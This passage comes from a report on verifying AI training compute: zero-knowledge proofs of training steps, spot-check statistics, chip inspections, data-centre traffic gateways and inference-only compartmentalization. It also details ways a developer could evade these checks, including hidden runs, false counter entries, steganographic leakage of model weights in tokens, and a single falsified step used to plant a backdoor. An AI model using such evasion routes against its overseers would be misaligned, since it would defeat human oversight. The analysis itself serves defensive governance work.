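The trainer produces the remaining proofs in response to challenges. Once the record is frozen, the verifier reveals a secret seed that determines which parts it will check. The trainer reloads the stored weights, repeats the chosen computation on ordinary chips and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove it ran a given program correctly. Here the program confirms that the numbers match the committed roots and recomputes a sample of them, following the chip's rounding rules.

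### Why the usual shortcut fails

Almost all the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication. In exact arithmetic, the verifier can check it with Freivalds' test, the random check behind VeriLoRA's method. To test whether AB = C, the verifier draws a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. In a finite field with q elements, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/q, according to *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (2021).

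The two sides of the test add up the same products in a different order, so with floating-point numbers an honest result can fail. Take a computer that keeps two significant digits, and let A = (1, 1) and r = (1, 1), while B has the rows (10, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.3). The computer gets C = (10, 0.9), because it rounds 10.4 to 10. The test then gives

Cr = 10 + 0.9 = 10.9, rounded to 11

Br = (10.6, 0.7), rounded to (11, 0.7)

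A(Br) = 11 + 0.7 = 11.7, rounded to 12

In exact arithmetic, both sides would be 11.3.

If the verifier accepted small differences, it would also accept wrong products whose errors are small enough. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) shows that the chance of missing a wrong product then depends on the size of its error relative to the machine's rounding error.

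Another idea is to turn the floating-point numbers into very large whole numbers and run the test on those. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each operation would then take about 121 times as much work. The exact product would also differ from the rounded one the chip computed, so the trainer would have to prove the rounding separately.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) may offer a theoretical way round this. It constructs proofs in which both the prover and the verifier round their numbers. An honest prover always passes if its result is within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact answer, and a result further off than a larger distance Δ almost always fails. If this worked for matrix products in training, a few checks could cover a whole product. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who had pointed to earlier work of this kind,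 thought such a method could make proofs 10 to 100 times cheaper.

But the proof would show only that a result is close to the exact answer, not that the chip produced it. A trainer could still shift results within the tolerance. The ratio between Δ and Δ₀ in Das and colleagues' bound also grows very quickly with the number of consecutive operations, so the method looks more useful for single matrix products than for a full pass through a 126-layer model.

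### Sampling the entries of a matrix

Without a shortcut, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fall back on spot checks within each product. The trainer commits to the whole result, the verifier picks k entries at random, and the checker recomputes each one. If a share f of the entries is wrong, the sample misses all of them with probability (1 − f)^k, the same formula as for segments of a run. For a miss probability of 10⁻²⁰ when 1% of the entries are wrong, k must satisfy

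0.99^k ≤ 10⁻²⁰

k ≥ 20 × ln 10 / −ln 0.99 = 46.05 / 0.01005 ≈ 4,582.1

so 4,583 entries are enough. The paper uses the approximation ln 0.99 ≈ −0.01, which gives its figure of 4,605.

A sample of 4,605 entries has a miss probability of 10⁻²⁰ only if the trainer changed at least 1% of the matrix. The largest weight matrices in the 405-billion-parameter model have 872 million entries each, so 1% is 8.7 million weights. If a trainer changes only the 16,384 incoming weights of one neuron, about 0.002% of the entries, the sample misses the change 92% of the time. Catching a change to 0.1% of the entries with a miss probability of 10⁻²⁰ takes 46,052 samples, and the proof requires about ten times as much computation.

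The check on the output of attention is weaker. The chip never stores the intermediate results of this calculation, so the checker has to recompute attention over the whole text for each sampled entry. To limit this work, the design samples only 500 of the output's entries, which leaves about a 0.7% chance of missing a change to 1% of all the entries.

### $14,000 to prove one step

The cost of a proof depends on the number of constraints, the equations that the computed values must satisfy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume about 90 constraints for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. A matrix entry that sums 16,384 products therefore takes about 1.5 million constraints.

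Every weight matrix takes part in three products in a training step, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For the largest matrices, the sums behind one entry of each product have a combined length of 71,680, so checking one such matrix takes

4,605 × 71,680 × 90 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁰ constraints

Each layer has seven weight matrices of various sizes. With attention and the activation functions, the total is about 2.1 × 10¹¹ constraints per layer, and for the whole model

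126 × 2.1 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints

If each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, 1,024 GPUs need about 7 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost is

7 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $14,000

Checking every entry would be hopeless. A single product in one attention layer would take 5 × 10¹³ constraints, about twice as many as the whole sampled step. The matrix sizes imply a total of about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ for the step, or roughly seven years on the same GPUs. (The paper puts the total at 5.5 × 10¹⁸, but its own matrix sizes do not add up to that.)

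Proving every step is impractical, even with sampled entries. Proving a run of 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the cost of the training, and would take 1,024 GPUs 80 years.

The calculation assumes that each step processes 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, the model behind these figures, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which corresponds to roughly 16 trillion tokens. If the whole run costs $100 million, training on 2,048 tokens costs a little over one cent, so the proof costs about a million times as much as the computation it checks.

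Proofs in fixed-point arithmetic take much less computation because they can use shortcuts like Freivalds' test. Xia and colleagues needed 327 seconds on one GPU to prove a low-rank fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the same step for a model with 405 billion parameters would take about three GPU-hours to prove. Including the gradients that low-rank fine-tuning leaves out would less than double that. The native design needs about 7,200 GPU-hours, even though it checks only a sample of each matrix product.

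Requiring proofs of the chip's own floating-point arithmetic therefore seems to raise the price by a factor of one or two thousand. A verifier could buy fixed-point proofs of many more steps for the same money, but those proofs would not match the floating-point record exactly, so the verifier would again need a tolerance that a trainer could exploit.

Training in 8-bit integers would avoid this choice, since Freivalds' test works on integers without modification. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no frontier model has been pre-trained entirely in that format.

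### What the proposed mix of challenges would catch

To keep the cost down, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a few full-step challenges and many narrow ones:

| What the trainer proves | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation in one step | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six neighbouring layers, forward or backward | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
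| A full step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget.

If the trainer cheated in 10% of the steps, ten full-step challenges include at least one bad step with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If it cheated in 1%, the probability is under 10%. The 10⁻²⁰ figure does not change these probabilities, because it applies to a single matrix product that the verifier has already chosen to check. The paper's probability of missing cheating over a whole run, 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, assumes 1,000 sampled steps, and proving that many in full would cost about $14 million instead of $140,000.

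How much the narrow challenges add depends on the fraction of each bad step that is false. In the table below, the verifier draws steps, layers and operations uniformly at random. A step contains about 2,650 matrix products, and every false product has enough wrong entries for the sample to expose it.

| Steps in which the trainer cheats | Ten full-step challenges alone | Whole mix, if everything in those steps is false | Whole mix, if one matrix product in each is false |
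|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | 85% |
| 1% | 10% | almost 100% | 17% |
| One step in 100,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 0.02% |

The 10,000 single-operation challenges are very cost-effective against a trainer who makes up entire steps, because each one tests a different random step and checking any operation in a made-up step exposes the cheating. They are much less useful if the trainer falsifies one operation and correctly computes everything else from its result.

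The second kind of cheat is realistic because, as with AFTUNE's blocks, a narrow proof does not check its committed inputs. A trainer could therefore feed the second layer numbers from an undeclared text. The verifier can detect these numbers only by issuing a challenge that covers the place where they entered, or by comparing them with traffic that its network devices recorded.

The narrow challenges may also miss the end of each step, where the optimizer changes the weights. The paper describes these challenges as checks of matrix products, activation functions, normalisation, and forward or backward passes, and places the weight update in the proof of a full step. If the narrow challenges leave out the update, a trainer who computes both passes honestly and then overwrites the weights once has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of facing a challenge that covers the change.

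Fixing this would take little compute. Checking one entry of an update takes a few operations instead of a sum of thousands of terms, so the verifier could test updates in many more steps. It would still be likely to miss a small edit, because it would check only a sample of the entries.

A better sample of full steps would cost more but might still be affordable. If the developer cheats in 10% of the steps, a 95% chance of catching it takes 29 full-step challenges, which cost about $400,000. If it cheats in 1% of the steps, the same chance takes 299 challenges, which cost $4.2 million. Checking only whether total compute stayed within a limit would cost much less, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate $15,000 to $25,000 for this.

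### Which numbers are measurements

The measurements concern the trainer's side. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues timed the repeatable mode on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs, as described earlier. They also tested a program for hashing the intermediate results, which slowed training by 1.6% to 3.3%. The cost estimate assumes that an optimised version will reduce the slowdown to between 0.5% and 1.5%.

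The estimated cost of the proofs depends on the assumed number of constraints and proving speed. One multiplication and addition could require anywhere from 50 to 150 constraints, so a full-step challenge would cost between about $8,000 and $24,000. The assumed proving speed is that of existing software on other tasks, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that it may be optimistic for floating-point arithmetic. If the real speed were a tenth of this, the mix would cost $3.3 million.

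The estimate for the opening proof, about $1,000, also looks too low. It assumes that the proof's cost falls in proportion to batch size, but the length of most of the sums is set by the model's width, whatever the batch size. A cost closer to $10,000 seems more likely, though this would hardly change the total.

Batch size matters far more for the full-step challenges. Trainers of large language models typically process one to ten million tokens per step, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). The gradient of a weight is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so checking one entry takes one to ten million multiplications instead of 2,048. The verifier samples 4,605 entries for each of the seven matrices in each layer. By the paper's method, a full-step challenge would cost roughly $200,000 to $2 million, and the ten in the mix $2 million to $20 million.

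This would be cheaper per token, since proving a step would cost about 30,000 times as much as running it, rather than a million times. But the total cost would no longer be a fraction of a percent of the budget.

The verifier could keep the price at $14,000 by proving only one random 2,048-token portion of a step, plus a check that the portions add up correctly. But a step of one to ten million tokens has about 500 to 5,000 such portions, so a trainer who adds undeclared text to one of them would usually pass even if the verifier drew that step.

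A run of 16 trillion tokens would also have more than 100,000 steps at these batch sizes, between 1.6 million and 16 million. The larger number of steps doesn't change the chance of catching a trainer who cheats in a fixed share of them, but it makes a single bad step even harder to find.

Storage is a smaller problem. The budget covers 16-bit copies of the weights for the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. The trainer also needs the optimizer's state to prove a weight update, and it has to recreate the data exactly from checkpoints to answer challenges about older steps.

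### What the design cannot prove yet

Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. VeriLoRA proves backward passes, but in fixed-point arithmetic and for fine-tuning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the floating-point proof the riskiest of their 13 open problems and set a modest first target of a model with a million parameters. They would have to redesign the protocol if they found a fundamental obstacle. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues still considered it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques.

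Floating-point proofs also have to match how each chip rounds, so each type of GPU currently needs its own hand-built set of constraints.

To compare a message recorded by the network devices with a committed array, the verifier must know which bytes on the cable belong to which numbers. This is difficult because Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for laying out the data, and its messages often contain partial sums instead of finished results. The devices also cannot record traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

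The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large models, such as Kimi K2 with about a trillion parameters, are mixtures of experts, in which a small part called the router selects the blocks that process each token. For these models, the trainer would also have to commit to the router's selections and prove that they follow from its scores, with a fixed rule for ties. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the cost to depend on how many weights are active for each token, so proving a training step would cost less than for a dense model of the same total size.

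For reinforcement learning, a proof would also have to show that the committed model wrote its own training text from committed random seeds. If a second model scores the answers, the trainer would need a verified record of that model's training too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, whose answers a fixed rule can check.

The estimate also omits training across several data centres. The verifier would need devices on all the links between them, and different organisations may control different stretches of the network.

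Wang has since sought funding to continue the theoretical work. In *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), an application on the research funding site Manifund, Wang says the most likely failure is that no protocol turns out to be both affordable and robust to attack. The 0.33% estimate is low because very few steps are checked in full, so it does not show whether a protocol can be both.

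*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running random samples of committed work on isolated machines, and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature enough to be the better choice.

### Proving one inference token in a billion

Sampling helps much more when single errors hardly matter. In 2026, a participant in an online forum considered a data centre that has promised only to run finished models and not to train new ones. The participant had proved that tiny models produced particular tokens, using the exact GPU arithmetic described in *Hawkeye* (2026). A proof took over a million times as long as the computation it covered. If the data centre sets aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs, it can prove this share of its tokens:

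0.001 / 1,000,000 = one in a billion

A data centre could secretly replace about a billion tokens with other data, on average, before the verifier sampled one of them. At a few bytes per token, a few gigabytes of hidden data could get out over the whole period. The participant thought that was too little to worry about, so even a million-fold overhead would be acceptable.

Two corrections came up in the discussion. One reply, relaying the view of experts in such proofs, objected that the proof must also cover every earlier token in the conversation. With 10,000 tokens of context, this would make the proof about 10,000 times as expensive.

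One proposed answer is for the data centre to publish hashes of the keys and values, the intermediate results that a model stores for each token to avoid recomputing them. The proof would then cover only the step from the stored results to the next token. The verifier would still need to check the stored results, but could do so by sampling the steps that produced them.

Another answer to the objection is that newer systems, described by Xia and colleagues, prove a whole generated text at once instead of proving the context again for each token. One of these systems proves 86 to 174 tokens per minute on a single machine, though only for models with up to 270 million parameters. It also needs 260 gigabytes of memory for an input of 1,024 tokens.

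The second correction came from the author. A false step can smuggle out more than the token, because its output also includes the new keys and values. For a large current model, these take up about 30 kilobytes per token, so a billion false steps could carry

1,000,000,000 × 30 kilobytes = 30 terabytes

The author still found this acceptable, which seems optimistic, since 30 terabytes can hold about 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight. Machines secretly training a model together could use such a channel to exchange updates. How useful it would be to them depends on how fast data can leave each machine, so the verifier would also want to cap network speed.

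Switching to whole-number arithmetic made the proofs about ten times faster in the author's tests, but it created another way to leak information. The whole-number version of a model sometimes prefers a slightly different token from the original, which gives the data centre some freedom to choose between them. It could use this freedom to hide about 0.3 bits in each token, roughly a tenth of the information a token can carry, without failing any proof.

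Another participant warned about mistakes in the proof software. If a programmer forgets a necessary constraint, the system will accept proofs of false statements, and sampling more tokens will not reveal the error. The constraints for floating-point training would be new and complicated, so they would need careful testing too.

Checking one in a billion training steps would be useless. Even a run of 16 million steps would most likely finish without a single check, and a trainer may need only one bad step to plant a backdoor.

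## Compute use that checks of a declared run do not cover

A valid training transcript shows that a developer did at least the recorded amount of computing, but checking compliance with a legal limit or a treaty requires evidence that the developer did no more than that. Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and the transcript passes every check. The developer may have stopped there, or it may have performed another 8 × 10²⁵ operations in other runs. Even a proof of every declared step would not distinguish between the two cases.

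Even a small sample of checks gives a fairly solid lower bound on the compute a trainer used. If the trainer had made up a tenth of the segments, 29 random checks would expose this 95% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the trainer did at least nine-tenths of the declared work. But no number of checks on the same transcript can set an upper bound on the trainer's total compute use.

### Computing that leaves no trace in the transcript

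The largest use of compute that checks of a declared run could miss would be a whole second run, in the same building or elsewhere. Smaller ones are part of ordinary development. A developer may train several versions of a model, discard all but the best, and present a flawless transcript of that one. When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers may go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there with different data. The abandoned steps used compute, but the final chain of checkpoints doesn't include them.

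The transcript also leaves out any training before the first checkpoint, as with an unproved base model, and any training after the last.

Late training can add more to a model's capability than its share of the compute suggests. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. A developer could leave a stage of that size out of its declaration and barely change the declared total, even though the stage produced much of the model's capability.

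Checks of a declared run also miss the compute used to produce training data, because the transcript contains the text but not the work of generating it. A forward pass takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so a model with ten times as many weights as the one being trained needs over three times as much compute to write the text as the smaller model needs to train on it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at each task during the run, and a record of only the weight updates would leave out that work.

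Lawmakers have to decide which of these uses count towards a limit. If discarded runs and generated data count, a transcript of one run can't show that a developer complied. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which could allow such uses to be reported together. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor this figure and others. The evaluators could catch errors and flattering definitions, but to rule out hidden work they would also need to know that the systems they can see cover all the company's chips.

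### Limits that rely on developers' own figures

The EU's threshold relies on what developers report. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, so did the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 United States executive order, which the government revoked in 2025. Companies usually keep secret how much compute they use, for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate it from prices, hardware and the models' behaviour.

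Public estimates of training compute can be far off. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of the models below this level advanced the frontier.

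The statement set off a debate on the forum LessWrong. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated that the first training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the statement, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used half as much hardware as first assumed and had trained in 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly halves the number of operations a chip can do. Together, these changes reduce the estimate to about a quarter of the original. A regulator who had trusted the first figure would have wrongly placed the models above a 10²⁶ threshold. Estimates this rough can expose a false declaration only if it is wrong by a very large margin.

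The statement also raises doubts about where to set the threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models. The company called that number a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, and has proposed 10²⁵ since June. A lower threshold covers more models, but a developer can then break the rule with a smaller run, which is easier to hide.

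Kaplan's article is mainly about a different measure, the loss a model reaches in pre-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies agree not to go below certain loss levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. A developer could prove a committed model's loss without proving how it trained the model. But Kaplan notes that pre-training loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, and a developer could still keep a better model undeclared.

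### Four ways to understate a declared run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyse four ways a trainer might use more compute than it declared while keeping a record of the run. They argue that each one takes few resources to detect.

In the first case, the trainer uses a wider model than it declared, with larger weight matrices. Each weight's position in the Merkle tree depends on the sizes of the matrices, so when the verifier asks for the weight at a certain position, the trainer has a different number there and cannot produce a matching path. One such request at the start of the run is enough to detect this.

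In the second case, the model has more layers than the trainer declares, say 120 instead of 100. The record stops at layer 100, but the model's predictions come from layer 120, so a proof that connects the last declared layer to the predictions will fail. The gradient recorded at layer 100 will also be wrong, because it has passed through 20 undeclared layers. A full-step challenge exposes this, but a narrow challenge to layer 5 would pass, so the statement by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues that a single challenge exposes it is not true of every challenge.

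In the third, the trainer uses α times as much data as it declared. A share 1/α of the batches then comes from the declared dataset and the rest does not. Each random check of a batch passes with probability 1/α, so the chance of detection after Q checks is

P(detect) = 1 − α^(−Q)

If a run used ten times the declared data, two checks will expose the excess with 99% probability. Reaching the same probability takes seven checks if the run used twice the declared data and 49 if it used 10% more. An excess of 1% would take 463 checks, but an excess that small hardly matters for a compute limit.

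In the fourth case, the trainer runs more steps than it declared, perhaps by going through the same data again, which the data check would not detect. Machines that share a model normally exchange gradients at every step, so the devices on the network cables can count the exchanges, and the verifier compares the count with the length of the record.

This comparison fails if the machines don't communicate at every step. In low-communication training, each machine or group of machines trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates. The network devices cannot detect traffic inside a machine, so they might count only one exchange for 30 training steps. This works only if the copy fits inside the machine. Eight H100 chips have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for even the 16-bit weights of a model with 405 billion parameters.

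All four checks assume that the record comes from the run the trainer wants to hide. A trainer could instead do a small run, which it records honestly, and a large run, which it doesn't record. The small run's weights, layers and data would pass. Only the network devices could reveal the large run, and only if that run used the cables they monitor.

A trainer could also do the undeclared work first and commit to the result as the declared run's starting weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a proof of the starting weights' origin as a later upgrade. Until that proof is available, the verifier could require starting weights generated from a public seed, as Choi and colleagues proposed for their tests of training data.

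### What a running counter can bound

The June 2026 design also includes a counter that adds up the compute of the run. Each step's proof shows that

F(t) = F(t − 1) + cost of step t

and that F(t) is below the declared limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that a trainer cannot exceed the limit without breaking the proof system. This would hold for the recorded run if the trainer proved every step, but in their design it proves only a sample.

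A proof of step t assumes that the earlier total, F(t − 1), is correct. Suppose each step takes 10²⁰ operations and the limit is 10²⁵, so the trainer reaches it after 100,000 steps. The trainer wants to run 150,000 steps, so at some point it subtracts 5 × 10²⁴ from the total. Every later addition is correct. If the verifier asks for proofs of ten random steps, the chance that one of them is the step with the false subtraction is 10 in 150,000, or 0.007%.

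The verifier has simpler ways to catch this. It can compare the counter's readings from different steps, since they are public. If every step takes the same amount of compute, it can also multiply the compute for one step by the number of entries in the record. Where steps differ in size, the trainer could prove the counter's arithmetic for every step without proving the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put this arithmetic at fewer than 100 constraints per step, or fewer than 15 million for 150,000 steps. At their assumed speed, one GPU could prove that in about 15 seconds, plus the time needed to link the steps.

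The total would then be correct for the declared steps, but it would leave out compute used for a second run, abandoned steps or writing the data, because none of these adds an entry to the record.

### Inspecting chips for traces of other runs

Shavit's method starts with the chips rather than the transcript. The chips' built-in software (firmware) logs fingerprints of the weights in memory, and the trainer must account for each fingerprint with a transcript. The firmware has to log them at random moments, or the trainer could put harmless weights into memory just before each fingerprint is taken.

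A trainer might disable the firmware or hide the log. Inspectors therefore pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the logs and look for signs of tampering. One chip from a hidden run is enough to expose it, so they don't have to inspect every chip.

The required number follows from the same reasoning as for random segments. Suppose a hidden run takes H operations over T days, and each chip can do a operations a day. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips. If the trainer owns C chips and each logs f snapshots a day on average, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence from the last Tₘ days is

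x = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

The first factor is the share of chips that took part in the run, and the second is the chance that such a chip logged at least one snapshot. To find evidence with probability p, inspectors need

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x)

chips over the whole run.

A company with 100,000 H100 chips could spread a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations over a year. At the chips' peak speed, the run would need 317 of them, or 0.32%. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month, so x, the share of all chips that log a snapshot of the run in a given month, is about 0.3%. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would need to examine about 760 chips over the year, or 63 a month. Stretching the run over a longer period hardly helps the company, because the run needs fewer chips at a time but each faces more rounds of inspection.

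Shavit also estimates how many inspections would be needed worldwide, assuming ten million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The number of inspections needed is proportional to the world's computing power and inversely proportional to the size of the run, so lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations requires about ten times as many inspections. The guarantee covers only runs that continue for at least another 10²⁵ operations past the 10²⁵ limit. A snapshot from before the limit shows nothing illegal, because the trainer could have stopped there. Inspectors have to examine more chips to find smaller violations.

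Shavit's design is untested and comes with a list of open problems. Its firmware must identify which part of a chip's memory holds a model, and inspectors must be able to detect tampering with the chip. Shavit would exempt a share of the chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, until there is a reliable way to tell these jobs from training. If several companies each contributed a few chips to a joint run, inspectors would have to sample from all their chips together. The trainer's transcripts must also be hard to forge, a problem that Proof-of-Learning did not solve.

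Inspectors also need a complete list of chips. Shavit would track every chip from the few factories that can make advanced ones to its final owner. But hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all. Even if only 0.1% of ten million H100 chips were missing from the list, those 10,000 chips could do 10²⁵ operations in 12 days at peak speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

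backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the post that opened the LessWrong debate, therefore sees Anthropic's statement as bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. At 40% of peak speed, the same 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may be among those that took more than 10²⁶.

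Undeclared chips don't have to be in one place. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that new training methods could let developers spread a frontier-scale run across scattered hardware so that no site has to register.

A power meter may reveal some runs from outside the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm that a large training run creates in a data centre's electricity use, and compares it with a data centre that mainly runs inference. Smaller training jobs make this harder because they add weaker rhythms in the same range. A meter also gives at most a reason to inspect, since it doesn't show which model a data centre is training or on what data.

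### Recording everything that leaves a data centre

Devices on a data centre's outside connections can give evidence about all the work done there, whether or not it appears in a transcript. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes all data going in and out. The operator stores the data, and the verifier receives only the hashes. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must show in a secure facility that its declared work produces exactly the corresponding data.

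If 0.1% of the records do not match the declared work, 3,200 random checks will find at least one mismatch with 96% probability, however much traffic there is. A company that secretly trained a model would then run a high risk of discovery if it sent the model out disguised as ordinary data.

The operator might instead hide information in the traffic, for example in the timing of messages or in header fields that can take any value. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that both sides generate together, and it releases messages on a fixed schedule. Each side uses its own devices and watches the other's through optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable without processing it. Neither side therefore has to trust a chip that the other made.

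Some room for hiding remains. If the verifier has to tolerate small numerical differences when it recomputes a model's answers, the operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues work this out for 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the operator could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls all the output of a fully used data centre. Exact recomputation would prevent most of this leakage. By faking hardware failures, the operator could send out only about 1,000 bits a day.

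The gateway makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but it doesn't prevent the work. A company could train a model behind the gateway and keep it there until monitoring ends. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want further evidence of how the chips are used. Unexplained chip time would have to be very small, because even 5% of the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips could do 10²⁵ operations in 23 days at peak speed.

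*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* names three measures, at least one of which would have to work before its author would be confident of slowing hidden training substantially:

- proofs of work or memory use that account for more than 95% of the computing;
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes;
- recomputing outputs so precisely that hidden messages take up less than 0.01% of the channel.

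To the author's knowledge, nobody had built a prototype that reached any of these levels. In a first test of memory wiping, clearing one rack of servers took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The 0.1 bits per token in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate is about 0.6% of what a token can carry and about 60 times the third level.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the gateway in hardware. They expect a small team to need a few months for a demonstration. The method works only if the gateway is the only way for data to leave, so guards and sensors have to rule out hidden cables, radio signals and smuggled drives. The method does not cover chips in other buildings.

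*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using such devices to identify every forward pass in a data centre, arguing that the total number of training operations is too coarse to verify most rules governments might want. It also points out that a mismatch does not show what caused it, so both sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate one.

### Proving that no frontier training took place

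If a data centre is allowed only to run finished models, the verifier needs a way to tell inference from training without learning the company's secrets, but doesn't need a transcript of training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, an ICML 2026 paper, bases a test for distinguishing the two on a property it calls compartmentalization.

Work has this property if it splits into many small, independent jobs. Before the test, the company commits to a frozen set of weights and code. It must then be able to reproduce each output using only the frozen set, a small input and a limited amount of computation. Answering a question fits this description, but pre-training a large model does not, because the final weights depend on all the training text and all the earlier computation.

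One of the paper's authors said in an online discussion that a prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, and that a training run on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, needs about a million times as much text and computing as answering one such prompt.

The company might try to split the training into pieces, each the size of an ordinary answer. But every piece needs the current weights and optimizer state. Because these change during training, they are not in the frozen set and would have to enter as input. For a large current model, they total 10 to 20 terabytes, five to ten million times the size of the prompt.

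The company can do the recomputation on its own hardware, so its weights and its customers' questions stay private. The verifier compares hashes of that hardware's inputs and outputs with hashes of the recorded traffic, and checks that each job stays within the limits. As with other spot checks, the company only has to recompute a random sample. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass the test while doing a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to evade it.

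Checking that a data centre only runs inference on a frozen set of weights would rule out more than a check of a declared run can. But generating training data is also inference, so a data centre that produces text for a secret training run elsewhere would pass. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating such text, and a much smaller hidden cluster could do the weight updates. The company would then have to bring the new weights back into the monitored data centre, so the verifier can make this harder by limiting how often the frozen weights change.

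Small updates might still get in as inputs unless the rules prevent it. The adapter with 2.1 million weights described earlier takes up about 4 megabytes in 16-bit precision, only twice as much as the million-token prompt. The argument is therefore more convincing for pre-training than for fine-tuning. The test also works only if the company can reproduce outputs exactly, and it covers only data centres that the verifier knows about.

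A cruder method is to limit how fast the machines can exchange data. If each rack of servers can send only 10 megabytes a second, transferring a gradient for a trillion parameters at one byte each takes more than a day. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses such limits and training methods that reduce communication. One recent run with a 72-billion-parameter model compressed its updates 146-fold and sent them only every 30 steps. With the same compression and interval, a trillion-parameter model might train only about ten times more slowly under the limit, though nobody has shown that the method works with the thousands of model copies a frontier data centre would need.

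Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that combines traffic limits with compartmentalization. The design is meant to make it uneconomic to train new models at least ten times the size of current ones. Even if it works, it would still allow training models of today's size.

### Which evidence each claim needs

The table applies to a random spot check of a committed transcript whose segments form one chain that ends in the delivered model.

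| Claim | What a passed spot check supports | What further evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer computed the declared steps correctly | Most steps are correct, but a few may be false | A proof or re-run of every step |
| The declared run produced the model in use | The record ends in the delivered model, but a false step may have altered it | A check of every step, and a comparison with the model in use |
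| The run started from untrained weights | Nothing | Starting weights that anyone can derive from a public seed |
| No undeclared data entered the run | Undeclared data did not enter a large share of the steps | A check of every step |
| The trainer did at least the declared computing | Roughly true | A larger sample, for a tighter bound |
| The declared run took no more computing than declared | The recorded steps hide no large excess | A count of steps from network devices, and proof that the starting weights are untrained |
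| The declared total includes discarded attempts and generated data | Nothing | An account of all chip time, and records of where the data came from |
| The trainer did no other large run | Nothing | A complete list of chips, with inspections or monitoring at every site |
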